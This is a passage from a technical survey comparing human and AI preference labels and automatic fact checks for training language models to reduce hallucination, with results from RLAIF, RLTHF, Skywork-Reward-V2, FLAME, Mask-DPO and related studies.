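
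### What Constitutional AI left to people

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) traces RLAIF to Constitutional AI, the 2022 Anthropic method in which a written rubric guides the AI labeller. Anthropic replaced only some of the human labels, training the reward model on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

Under that division, people probably still supplied most of the labels relevant to factual accuracy, because an error such as a wrong date of birth makes an answer less helpful but seldom makes it harmful. The final model did better than one trained with SFT alone. However, as Lee and colleagues point out, Anthropic didn't compare human and AI labels directly, so its results can't show what happens to accuracy when people stop judging it.

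### The same training with different labels

Lee and colleagues made that comparison with PaLM 2, Google's 2023 family of language models. They used the extra-small version for the policy and reward models and the large version for the AI labeller. They took about 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries that people had already compared, then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs. They did the same with two sets of more than 40,000 conversations, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

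The AI labeller had instructions to consider accuracy. For summaries, the prompt defined it as whether the facts matched the post, and for helpful dialogue it asked for the more helpful and honest response. Human raters then ranked the finished models' answers, with three raters for each set:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Raters preferred RLAIF to SFT | 71% | 63% |
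| Raters preferred RLHF to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| Raters preferred RLAIF to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. On the harmlessness task, raters considered 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT.

RLAIF and RLHF lengthened summaries by about the same amount, which accounted for some of their gain over SFT. Summaries averaged 164 characters with RLAIF, 161 with RLHF and 132 with SFT. After a statistical correction for length, the win rate over SFT fell from 71% to 59% for RLAIF and from 73% to 61% for RLHF.

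Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label cost 67 cents. At those rates, labeling 92,000 pairs would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with humans.

Besides being trained on different labels, the two reward models for summaries started from different versions of the extra-small model, because each was more accurate that way. A language model also helped to choose the final version of every policy, so even the RLHF policy depended partly on AI judgement. Neither detail seems important enough to explain the equal win rates.

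The use of win rates as the outcome is a bigger problem for judging factual accuracy. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the answers with factual errors, and raters like them could easily score two models as equal when one made more mistakes. Although the equal win rates are good evidence that AI labels can produce answers as popular as those from human labels, they are only weak evidence about whether those answers are as accurate.

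### How good the AI labels have to be

The large version of PaLM 2 agreed with the human choice between two summaries 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the small version and 62.7% for the extra-small one. An earlier estimate put agreement between human labellers on this dataset at 73 to 77%. Comparing the two figures may overstate the large model's reliability relative to a person's, because Lee and colleagues tested the AI labellers only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, and those are probably easier.

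The extra-small labeller was also very sensitive to the order of the answers. When Lee and colleagues swapped them, it chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the large model. Averaging the two judgements pushes the label for such a pair towards 50:50, so the reward model learns little from the pair but isn't badly misled by it.

This may explain why weak labels worked so well. The policy trained on the extra-small model's labels beat SFT 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the large model's labels. After correction for length, both rates were 59%. Either good summaries don't require very good labels, or comparison with SFT is too coarse a test to detect the difference.

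Another experiment by Lee and colleagues favours the second explanation. They used two prompts with the large labeller, and the labels matched human choices 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. Raters preferred the policy trained on the labels that matched more often in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% after the length correction. Oddly, the losing policy's reward model predicted human choices better, with 77.9% accuracy against 74.2%. With only two policies, the result is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to judge labels only by how well a reward model trained on them predicts human choices.

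A much larger labeller doesn't guarantee better agreement with humans, and the way a developer asks for the label can matter more than the size of the model. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on the same three kinds of task. The model matched the human choice 72.8% of the time when it compared two summaries, and 79.3% when it scored each summary separately. For harmlessness, the same change raised agreement from 60.3% to 81.6%.

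Inconsistency among people also limits how high agreement can go. Suppose any two people agree on 75% of pairs, and all pairs are equally difficult. If each person picks the majority's answer with probability $q$, then

$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.75$$

which gives $q\approx0.85$. Even a labeller that always knew the majority's choice would match a single person's label only about 85% of the time. The remaining disagreements aren't necessarily AI mistakes, and on factual questions the AI labeller could be right and the person wrong.

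Developers can cut costs further by replacing the AI labeller with simple rules, but such rules can miss factual errors. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) combined several rules into a labelling program. In one pair, the program ranked the reply "What year?" above the correct answer. In another, it ranked a longer, more detailed response above the concise one that people had marked as correct. None of the rules checked whether an answer was true, and the paper notes that adding such a check would make the method expensive.

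### Invented details in summaries

Lee and colleagues read the RLHF and RLAIF summaries to look for differences. In some cases, the model trained on human labels invented a detail when the one trained on AI labels did not. Besides the summary that gave a Reddit author's age as 20, they show an RLHF summary in which the author calls themselves lazy after sleeping through a class. The RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences or a closing question that wasn't in the original post.

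These examples don't establish that AI labels made the model more faithful. Lee and colleagues asked annotators to rank summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which model had written them. The models' scores did not differ significantly. In one of the paper's examples, the RLAIF summary also gets a fact wrong. The person who wrote the post had bought a computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr, but the summary gives the computer's price as 7,000 kr.

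Seventy examples are enough to detect only a large difference. In a simple head-to-head comparison, one model would have to win about 63% of the time for the result to be significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 15% in the share of summaries with an invented detail, a test would need about 900 summaries from each model. The blind ranking therefore can't rule out a useful gain or a harmful loss in accuracy from AI labels.

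The AI labeller, which wrote out its reasons before giving a label, also made mistakes. It rejected one summary for claiming that a woman had graduated from college, but the summary had mentioned her "lack of college graduation". Training on labels based on nonexistent errors can teach the policy to avoid true statements.

Summaries are also a favourable case for AI labels, because the labeller can compare each summary with the original post. When a user asks an open question, an AI labeller without a search tool can rely only on what it learned in training. If the labeller and the policy belong to the same family of models, they may well have learned the same false claims, which the labels then can't correct. Lee and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

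Lee and colleagues tested whether human and AI labels work better together. When the reward model was trained on both, the resulting summaries beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference wasn't significant. If human and AI labellers mostly notice the same things, combining their labels adds little information. Lee and colleagues suggested other combinations, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved model's answers.

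### Models that describe images

Research on image-describing models has measured hallucination more directly. These models' false claims are usually visible mistakes, such as mentioning a clock that isn't in the picture, so people can catch them more easily than a wrong date.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained LLaVA-RLHF on 10,000 human preferences that cost $3,000. Crowdworkers had to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and consider helpfulness only if the answers were equal on that measure.

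Even with these instructions, the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations. Sun and colleagues doubted that more preference labels would solve this, because the reward model itself was poor at matching text to images. Instead, they gave the reward model extra information, such as five written captions for each picture, so that it could check an answer's claims against a reference. The reward also penalized wrong answers to questions with a known answer, and it penalized length because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

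The resulting model scored 60% higher than other models on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions that Sun and colleagues designed to reveal hallucinations. The preference labels don't account for all of this improvement, because the system also had the captions, the penalties and better SFT data. People had supplied much of that extra material as reference answers and descriptions. The project kept the number of preference labels modest by drawing on this existing human work.

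One example from Sun and colleagues shows how a more helpful answer can go beyond the evidence. A sign in a photograph reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and the reference answer, based on that sign, is that the photograph shows an airport in Houston. The SFT model answered "the Houston airport", while LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and said the photograph showed the baggage claim area. They present this as an improvement in helpfulness, but Houston has more than one airport, and the sign's wording doesn't identify which.

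*RLAIF-V* (2024) used AI labels for the same purpose. It reduced object hallucination, in which a model mentions things that aren't in the image, by a relative 80.7% for LLaVA 1.5 and 76.8% for OmniLMM. OmniLMM labelled its own answers, which shows that a labeller can reduce this kind of error without being stronger than the model being trained. On a broader test, the trained OmniLMM still had an overall hallucination rate of 35.6%, lower than GPT-4V's.

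These results show that AI labels can greatly reduce hallucination, but not that they are better than human labels. The 60% for LLaVA-RLHF is an improvement in a benchmark score, while the figures for *RLAIF-V* are reductions in an error rate, and the projects started from different models. Both also measure agreement with an image that the labeller can see. Checking whether a photograph contains a clock is a very different task from recalling a fact, such as when a cellist began to play.

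People can also provide more information per label. *RLHF-V* (2023) is based on fine-grained human corrections. The DPO loss shows why a correction can be worth more than a choice between two answers. A model's log-probability for an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose a model writes "a kitchen with a table, two chairs and a clock", a person changes "clock" to "calendar", and the corrected text becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. Every token before the change is the same in both answers, so the terms for those tokens cancel in the DPO loss and the update concerns only the mistake.

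### Deciding which pairs people should label

If most AI labels are good enough, a developer can send the difficult pairs to people and have a model label the rest. The developer then needs a way to identify the difficult pairs without first paying people to label every pair.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to look for suspicious AI labels. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. They then calculate the gap between its scores for the two answers in each training pair:

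$$\Delta=r_\phi(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r_\phi(x,y_{\text{rejected}})$$

A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern in the data, and Xu and colleagues treat such labels as probably correct. A gap near zero means that the reward model gives little support for the label. A large negative gap means that the label contradicts the pattern.

The method sorts the pairs by gap and finds the points where the curve bends sharply. If the group of safe labels ends at a gap of 2, for example, the method automatically reverses labels with a gap below −2, assuming the AI labeller made a mistake. People label the doubtful pairs, starting at −2 and working upwards. A new reward model learns from the human labels and the safe AI labels, and the process repeats.

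On two public datasets, one of Reddit summaries and one of helpful and harmless conversations, this method matched the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human effort. For 92,000 pairs, that would be about 6,000 human labels. Models trained with DPO on the selected data did better than those trained on the full set of human labels.

Those results concern agreement with human preferences, not factual accuracy, and the selection rule could handle factual errors badly. Suppose the AI labeller usually picks the more fluent answer and overlooks false dates. The reward model learns to score fluent answers higher, so when the labeller prefers a fluent answer with a false date, the gap is large and positive and the method treats the label as safe. If the labeller does notice a false date in one pair and chooses the plainer, accurate answer, the reward model may score the fluent answer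 so much higher that the method reverses the correct label without human review.

Xu and colleagues do ask people to check a sample of the safe labels, but the sample contains fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, or fewer than 100 in a dataset of 100,000. A check that small can catch an AI labeller that has misunderstood the task, but it will probably miss errors the labeller makes only occasionally. A random audit of the kind described in the section on theory would at least estimate how common such errors are.

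### People who guide the AI labeller

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels both to find the reward model's errors and to teach the AI labeller. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI gathered 40 million existing preference pairs, more than 99% of which contained text generated by language models. They kept 26 million to train reward models.

Human annotators first checked a small part of the data under strict rules. They could use search engines and language models but made the final decision themselves, and they had to use a search engine for any task that involved fact-checking. They prioritized pairs with an objective answer and discarded pairs in which neither response was clearly better.

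Liu and colleagues then tested a reward model on the human-checked pairs and searched for unlabelled pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model assigned to the correct choice, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A wrong prediction led to eight new pairs, a correct one with 60% confidence to four, and a correct one with 90% confidence to just one. A group of language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples that people had already checked. Liu and colleagues repeated this process eight times.

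This rule has an advantage over the one in *RLTHF* because it starts from errors that people have confirmed. If the human-checked set includes a pair where the reward model confidently prefers a fluent answer with a false date, the method looks for similar pairs. It can still miss kinds of errors that the set doesn't contain.

After these rounds, the process ran without people. Liu and colleagues used the AI labellers, their best general reward model and a reward model trained only on human-checked labels to decide which of the remaining labels to keep. When annotators checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those that the models had reversed.

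To compare labelling methods, Liu and colleagues used several of them to relabel the human-checked pairs. The table shows how often each method matched the original labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

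Guided AI labelling did better than people alone, with a larger lead on objective pairs (12 points, compared with 8). The original labellers had access to search engines and AI tools, so the test favours methods that use similar help. The test also measures agreement with those labels, which may contain errors. "Objective" covers mathematics and programming as well as facts about the world, so 93% is not a rate of factual accuracy.

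The most useful result for the question of amount comes from a smaller experiment. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three comparable sets of pairs in different ways, and then measured how much each set improved a reward model's average benchmark score:

| What annotators had | Gain in reward-model score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| Added notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
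| The full procedure, with search engines and AI tools | 3.2 points |

Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is much less likely to be. The two gains suggest that people add little to a modern dataset if they only read two answers, but a lot if they look things up.

Human guidance also improved the reward model over the whole process. After eight rounds, the model scored 79.0 with human-guided filtering and 83.0 when Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels judged to be wrong. Without human guidance, the scores were 74.2 and 74.5. The gap may understate the value of human work, because the version without guidance still used a reward model selected with the help of human-checked labels.

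Adding more data did not make up for poor labels. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced almost no improvement, while a model trained on about 290,000 selected pairs beat the best previous open reward model, which was almost nine times larger. Human annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, which is less than half a percent of the final 26 million. Each pair cost between 10 and 70 cents to label.

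This appears to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that AI labels alone were good enough, but the two studies used different human labels and measured different outcomes. Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with ordinary human preferences and measured how much people liked the resulting answers. Liu and colleagues used carefully checked human labels and measured how well reward models chose correct answers, among other skills. AI labels may be an adequate replacement for quick human opinions but not for carefully checked ones.

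Liu and colleagues measured factual accuracy in the reward model, using the factuality part of *RewardBench 2*. Their main model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.6%, compared with 69.9% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. The new model had different training data as well as more human guidance, so the improvement cannot be attributed to human guidance alone. Policies trained with the new reward model also did better than those trained with older ones, but on general chat benchmarks rather than tests of factual accuracy.

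### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary the number or share of human labels, keep everything else fixed and measure the factual accuracy of the trained policy. The nearest ones each lack part of this:

| Experiment | What changed | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | All human labels or all AI labels | Human preference, and accuracy on 70 summaries |
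| Xu and colleagues | 6 to 7% human labels or all human labels | Agreement with human preferences |
| Liu and colleagues | AI labelling with or without human guidance | Reward-model scores |
| Sun and colleagues | Training method, with 10,000 human preferences | Hallucination about images |
| Wu | Share of human labels swapped at random | Reward-model rankings and score gaps |

Only Wu tested a full range of label proportions, but it varied the share of wrong labels. Swapping 10% of the labels barely changed the reward model's accuracy, yet it reversed the model's preference on 11% of pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average. Average scores are therefore not enough, because they would barely change even if the pairs that went wrong were the ones with factual errors.

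A direct experiment would train several copies of one model on the same pairs of answers and change only who labelled them. It would also need to separate the effect of the number of human labels from the effect of how carefully they were made. For example, it could compare 1,000 and 10,000 labels from annotators who read quickly with the same numbers from annotators who look up the facts. At 67 cents for a quick label and 70 cents for a checked one, the highest price in Liu and colleagues' project, 10,000 of each would cost about $13,700, and the smaller sets could be drawn from the larger ones. Checking 900 answers from each of the four resulting models at $4 per answer would cost another $14,400. The total is small for a large AI developer, but it excludes computing costs and assumes that annotators can check both answers in a pair for far less than the $4 that Min and colleagues paid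 to check a single biography.

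## Preference pairs built from automatic fact checks

Developers can also build preference pairs without human judgments of whole answers. A program checks the claims in each answer, and the answer with the larger share of correct claims is marked as preferred. Tian and colleagues tried this in 2023, and later projects have extended it. The resulting models make fewer errors on questions like those in training, but they improve less on other kinds of questions and sometimes become less accurate.

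### From ten biographies to 45 pairs

Tian and colleagues had Llama-1 7B, an early open model from Meta, write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. It also wrote six answers to each of 900 questions about 150 medical conditions. The researchers then scored every biography and answer in two ways and trained a separate model on each set of scores.

The first score is FActScore, which uses Wikipedia as its source. GPT-3.5 extracts the atomic claims, and a small model trained for fact-checking compares each one with the relevant article.

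The second score uses no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and Llama-1 7B answers that question 20 times. The program groups matching answers, and the share in the largest group becomes the claim's score. If 15 of the 20 answers agree, the claim scores 0.75. The whole response's score is the average over its claims. The questions need careful wording, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might split the answers between "cello" and "basketball" even if the model consistently identifies him as a cellist.

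Every two answers to the same prompt then form a pair, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, and six medical answers make 15:

$$296\times\binom{10}{2}=13{,}320\qquad\qquad 900\times\binom{6}{2}=13{,}500$$

The final numbers are slightly lower because the program drops ties. The model first goes through SFT on all the answers, good and bad, and then through DPO on the pairs.

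The dataset contains less information than the number of pairs suggests. All 45 pairs for one person come from ten scores, so a mistake in scoring one biography can affect nine pairs.

Scoring mistakes are harmless, however, if they shift every answer's score by the same amount, because the same answer still wins. Tian and colleagues grouped the 20 answers either by simple word matching or by using GPT-3.5 to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. Word matching is cruder, but it led to more accurate biographies (84.0% of claims correct, versus 79.4%). They suspect that word matching errs in the same direction every time, while GPT-3.5 errs in both.

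### The gain for biographies

The table shows the average number of claims per biography for four versions of Llama-2 7B, tested on 59 people who were not in the training data.

| Version | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model, trained with RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% |
| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| SFT, then pairs from Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
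| SFT, then pairs from self-consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

Tian and colleagues report a 58% cut in the error rate, which compares the Wikipedia version with the chat model:

$$1-\frac{1-0.895}{1-0.748}=1-\frac{0.105}{0.252}\approx0.58$$

The same calculation gives 39% for self-consistency. On the medical questions, Wikipedia checks raised the share of correct claims from 63.6% for the chat model to 78.3%, which cut the error rate by 40%.

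The 58% doesn't isolate the benefit of replacing human labels with fact checks. Meta trained its chat model for all kinds of conversation, using its own data and training process, while the other versions were trained on the exact task in the test. Nobody trained a version on human labels for the same pairs of biographies, so the experiment can't show whether careful human labels would have worked as well.

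Two comparisons are fairer tests of the fact checks themselves. Adding the Wikipedia pairs to SFT raised the share of correct claims from 70.1% to 89.5%. The model also stated more correct facts, so it hadn't just learned to say less. Adding the new training to the chat model raised its share of correct claims from 74.8% to 83.1% with Wikipedia checks and to 81.2% with self-consistency, cutting the error rate by about a third and a quarter, respectively. The medical gains were smaller, from 63.6% to 68.2% and 64.5%, respectively.

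Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to label the preference pairs and to test the model, so the model might have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. To check, they paid people on Prolific to count the facts and errors in answers from Llama-1 7B by comparing them with a specified Wikipedia article. For biographies, accuracy by human count was 58.2% after SFT and 84.6% after training on the Wikipedia pairs, a gain of 26 points, close to the 25 measured with FActScore. For medical answers, the gain was 18 points by human count and 27 by FActScore, so FActScore seems to have overstated the improvement there.

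The training also made the models' sentences simpler and less conversational, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. The labels counted only correct claims, so they did not reward telling a life story well.

### Why more accurate examples can make a model less accurate

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that training a model on more accurate text can make its own writing less accurate. In a pilot study, they had Llama-2 7B write biographies of 495 people, once from memory and once with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The passages raised the biographies' FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained copies of the model on the two sets of biographies and tested them on 183 other people, without any passages.

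| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on pairs from memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO with retrieval texts preferred to texts from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training the model to imitate the more accurate texts made it slightly less accurate than training it to imitate its own answers. Using those texts as the preferred answers in DPO reduced accuracy far more. Only training on pairs of the model's own answers improved on the original model.

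Lin and colleagues explain this by what the model has already learned. Suppose a training text gives an obscure actor's birthplace, which the model has never learned. The model can lower its loss by memorising that fact, but it can also pick up a general habit of naming a specific birthplace whether or not it has learned the right one. When it then writes about a new person without the retrieved passages, it follows the same habit and invents details. The model's own answers contain mostly information it already associates with the subject, and ranking them trains it to favour the claims it gets right.

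Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, saw the same effect in Llama-3.1 8B but suspect a different cause. When the model could read a reference document while writing the preferred answers but not the rejected ones, training lowered the share of accurate sentences from 49.2% to 39.4%. When it had no document for either answer, training raised the share to 77.5%. They point out that in the pairs that lowered accuracy, the two answers came from different prompts, so DPO rewards not only accuracy but also anything else that tends to separate the two groups, such as dense detail.

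Answer length gives this second explanation some support. After DPO on retrieval texts, the model in the pilot study wrote about 48 claims per biography, although neither source of training text averaged more than 37 on the same test. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the average answer grew from about 5 sentences to nearly 13. When they took both answers in each pair from another model, InternLM2, accuracy rose to 59.4%. Text from elsewhere can therefore help if both answers have the same origin, though less than the model's own text. But a mismatch within pairs can't explain the lower score after SFT, which uses no pairs. That drop was only 2.2 points, so the evidence for unfamiliar knowledge alone is weaker than the fall to 23.5 suggests.

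This account implies that training on human-written examples can make a model less accurate, because people know or look up things that the model doesn't know. Lin and colleagues tested this with Llama-2 70B and 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. SFT on these answers lowered the biography score from 53.1 to 44.7. This comparison is not quite fair, since the original model had five sample biographies in its prompt and wrote about 29 claims per biography, compared with 48 after SFT. For a better comparison, they trained another version in which the model's own answers to factual instructions replaced the human ones. That version scored 49.5, although it too wrote fewer claims than the version trained only on human answers.

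A person who chooses between two of the model's own answers adds no unfamiliar facts to the training text, however much that person knows, so none of this is an argument against human labels. The risk arises when people write the answers. It is probably smaller for tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the facts. This may be why SFT on contractors' examples reduced made-up information so much in OpenAI's 2022 experiment.

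### Combining fact checks with general preferences

Biography writing is an easy case for a factual reward because accuracy is nearly all that matters. An assistant also has to tell stories and give advice. Lin and colleagues designed their full method, which makes two changes to ordinary training, to handle this mix of tasks.

The first change is to the SFT examples. The model sorts the instructions by whether answering them requires factual knowledge from Wikipedia. For the 1,013 that do, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, the model writes its own example answers after seeing five human answers to similar instructions. The other instructions, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human answers.

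The second change adds 4,211 preference pairs for factual instructions to the DPO data. Each pair contains the most and least accurate of several answers. The baseline already used about 18,500 pairs, which the model had labelled itself by scoring how well each answer followed the instruction. To keep training for accuracy from reducing helpfulness, the researchers discarded new pairs in which the two answers differed widely in how well they followed the instruction.

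The full method raised the biography score from 42.3 to 47.9, the reported gain of 5.6 points. The model's biographies contained slightly more correct facts (25.9, up from 24.6) and fewer false ones (28.5, down from 35.0). An AI judge preferred its answers to the baseline's 51.2% of the time on 805 general instructions, so the extra accuracy did not reduce general quality. Both models learned general preferences from AI labels, so the gain shows what fact checks add to RLAIF but not how they compare with human labels.

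The fact-checked pairs account for only part of the gain. Used alone, they raised the biography score by 2.6 points, while changing the SFT examples raised it by 4.0. On two broader sets of factual instructions, the pairs helped more than the SFT change did.

Training on only the general pairs raised the SFT model's false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. Training on only the factual pairs lowered them to 23.9, but the model won just 40.8% of comparisons with the baseline. The researchers use biographies of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, to illustrate a good compromise. The baseline wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the new model wrote a short one. For Ji Sung, a much better-known actor, both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies.

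Meta's 70B chat model had the highest win rate in these tests, 66.2%, but its biographies scored only 33.2% for accuracy. Tian and colleagues had measured 74.8% for the smaller 7B version. The newer test included obscure people as well as famous ones, and the 70B model made about 67 claims per biography, compared with 25 in the earlier test. Percentages from different biography tests therefore don't show which model is more accurate.

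### Questions of a different kind

A model trained on biographies might learn something general about sticking to what it knows, or it might only learn to write better biographies. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested this by training two chat models on about 2,700 pairs of biographies, ranked by FActScore. They then tested the models on biographies and three other tasks. FAVA has open-ended requests for information, for which they also used FActScore. The other two were short factual questions and questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics. (He received the prize for 1921.)

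The table gives the results for DPO. "Atomic pairs" are an additional kind of training data that the researchers designed after seeing the first results.

| Model and test | Before | After DPO | With atomic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B: biographies | 82.1% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| Llama-2 7B: open-ended requests | 60.4% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama-2 7B: false premises | 23.0% | 36.2% | 39.0% |
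| Llama-2 7B: short questions | 68.1% | 65.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3 8B: biographies | 86.4% | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3 8B: open-ended requests | 69.1% | 72.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3 8B: false premises | 82.9% | 56.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3 8B: short questions | 74.3% | 70.2% | 77.3% |

Biographies improved by 5 to 6 points and other long answers by 2 to 3. Both models became slightly worse at short questions. On false-premise questions, Llama-2 gained 13 points but Llama-3 lost 27, a loss that would not have shown up in a test of biographies alone.

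To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues counted the words chosen by the trained model that ranked lower in the original model's predictions. In Llama-2, such changes were about three times as common in biographies as in open-ended answers. They conclude that the training barely changed the model's behaviour on other tasks, a problem they call under-alignment. This explanation fits the small gain on open-ended requests, but it fits the false-premise results much less well, because a model whose behaviour hardly changed wouldn't lose 27 points.

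Their remedy was to add preference pairs about single claims. They took claims from the training biographies and asked the model several times whether each was true. They took mixed replies as a sign of partial knowledge and paired a correct reply with an incorrect one. Adding 2,063 of these atomic pairs gave both models a higher average score than DPO on biographies alone. Llama-3's average was still 76.2%, down from 78.2% before any training. With three of the four other training algorithms, its average rose above that starting point, mainly because the model became very good at rejecting false premises. Practice in judging whether statements are true may well help with that test.

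As the number of biography pairs grew, Llama-2's accuracy on short questions fell sharply, and its scores on biographies and open-ended requests soon stopped improving. This is an important limit on the benefit of producing cheap automatic labels in very large numbers.

Variety seems to matter more. Gu and colleagues trained on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics, then repeated the training with a third of the questions. When that third came from only 894 topics, 65.0% of sentences in the test answers were accurate. When it covered all 2,682 topics, with one question each, 69.0% were accurate. The full set reached 77.5%, so more data did help here. None of the test topics appeared in training, but the test questions were of the same general type, so this is an easier form of transfer than moving from biographies to false premises.

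### Labels for single sentences

Ordinary DPO rewards any errors in the preferred answer and penalises any facts in the rejected one. Gu and colleagues addressed this by having a model called ANAH-v2 mark each sentence as accurate or hallucinated. Their version of DPO then ignores the wrong sentences in the preferred answer and the right sentences in the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{i\in\text{right}(y_w)}\rho_i-\beta\sum_{j\in\text{wrong}(y_l)}\rho_j\Big)\Big],\qquad \rho_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}$$

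Here $s_i$ is the sentence at position $i$, and $s_{<i}$ is the text before it.

The long biography of Yo-Yo Ma from the first section has three sentences, and the second and third contain one error each. If it is the preferred answer, the model learns only from the first sentence, so the update no longer encourages the claim that Lang Lang is a violinist. If it is the rejected answer, the update discourages all of the second and third sentences, including the true claims that Ma graduated from Harvard and founded the Silk Road Project. Labels for atomic claims would be more exact, but a claim doesn't always correspond to a separate stretch of text.

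On 177 test questions, the method raised Llama-3.1 8B's share of accurate sentences from 49.2% to 77.5%, while ordinary DPO on the same kind of data reached 68.4%. The 70B version of the model scored 53.4% without this training. However, ANAH-v2 was used both to score these answers and to label the training data. When the answers were scored with FActScore instead, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 25.6%, with ordinary DPO at 23.4%. The total gain was then 6 points rather than 28, and the advantage over ordinary DPO was 2 points rather than 9. The two scorers count different things, so the point gains aren't strictly comparable, but using the same model for labelling and scoring probably inflated the larger figures somewhat.

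The model also wrote biographies, which were not part of its training. Their score rose from 30.3 to 39.4, close to the 70B model's 40.5. False claims per biography fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, a loss of about one correct claim for every three or four false ones removed. That may be a good trade, but in Tian and colleagues' Llama-2 result, the number of correct claims rose after SFT.

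Gu and colleagues argue that the training changes what the model knows, not just which answers it tends to give. They sampled many answers to each question and kept the most accurate one. With one answer per question, the original model scored 47.8% and the trained model 70.7%. With the best of 256, they scored 81.0% and 94.1%. The gap narrowed from 23 points to 13, and the researchers take what remained as evidence of a change in knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that training only made the model give its better answers more often, which would still leave it some advantage after 256 attempts. The labels only rank answers that the original model could already write, and the original model's best of 16 answers scored 73.4%, slightly higher than a single answer from the trained model.

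### Correcting preferences that people or models have already given

Fact checks can also overrule existing preference labels. For example, a labeller might prefer an answer that confidently names Sydney as Australia's capital to one that says "Canberra". In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) look for such pairs and swap the labels. They keep the original preference when both answers are factual or neither is, so people or AI judges still decide on other aspects of quality.

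The dataset began as a public collection of about 80,000 pairs, with preferences from both people and models. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as factual or hallucinated, and a language model added false versions of correct answers. The final 45,000 pairs included 20,000 in which the preferred answer was factual and the rejected one was not.

These 20,000 pairs also get extra weight in training. Let $m$ be the amount by which the model has come to favour the preferred answer, measured as the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. The new loss is

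$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 for these pairs and 0 for all others. Ordinary DPO eases off once the model favours the right answer. If $\beta$ is 0.1, for instance, the strength of the update has fallen to 12% of its maximum when $m$ reaches 20. With $\lambda$ at 100, the value the researchers recommend, it is still above 99.9%. The model therefore keeps learning from differences in accuracy long after it would have moved on from a difference in style.

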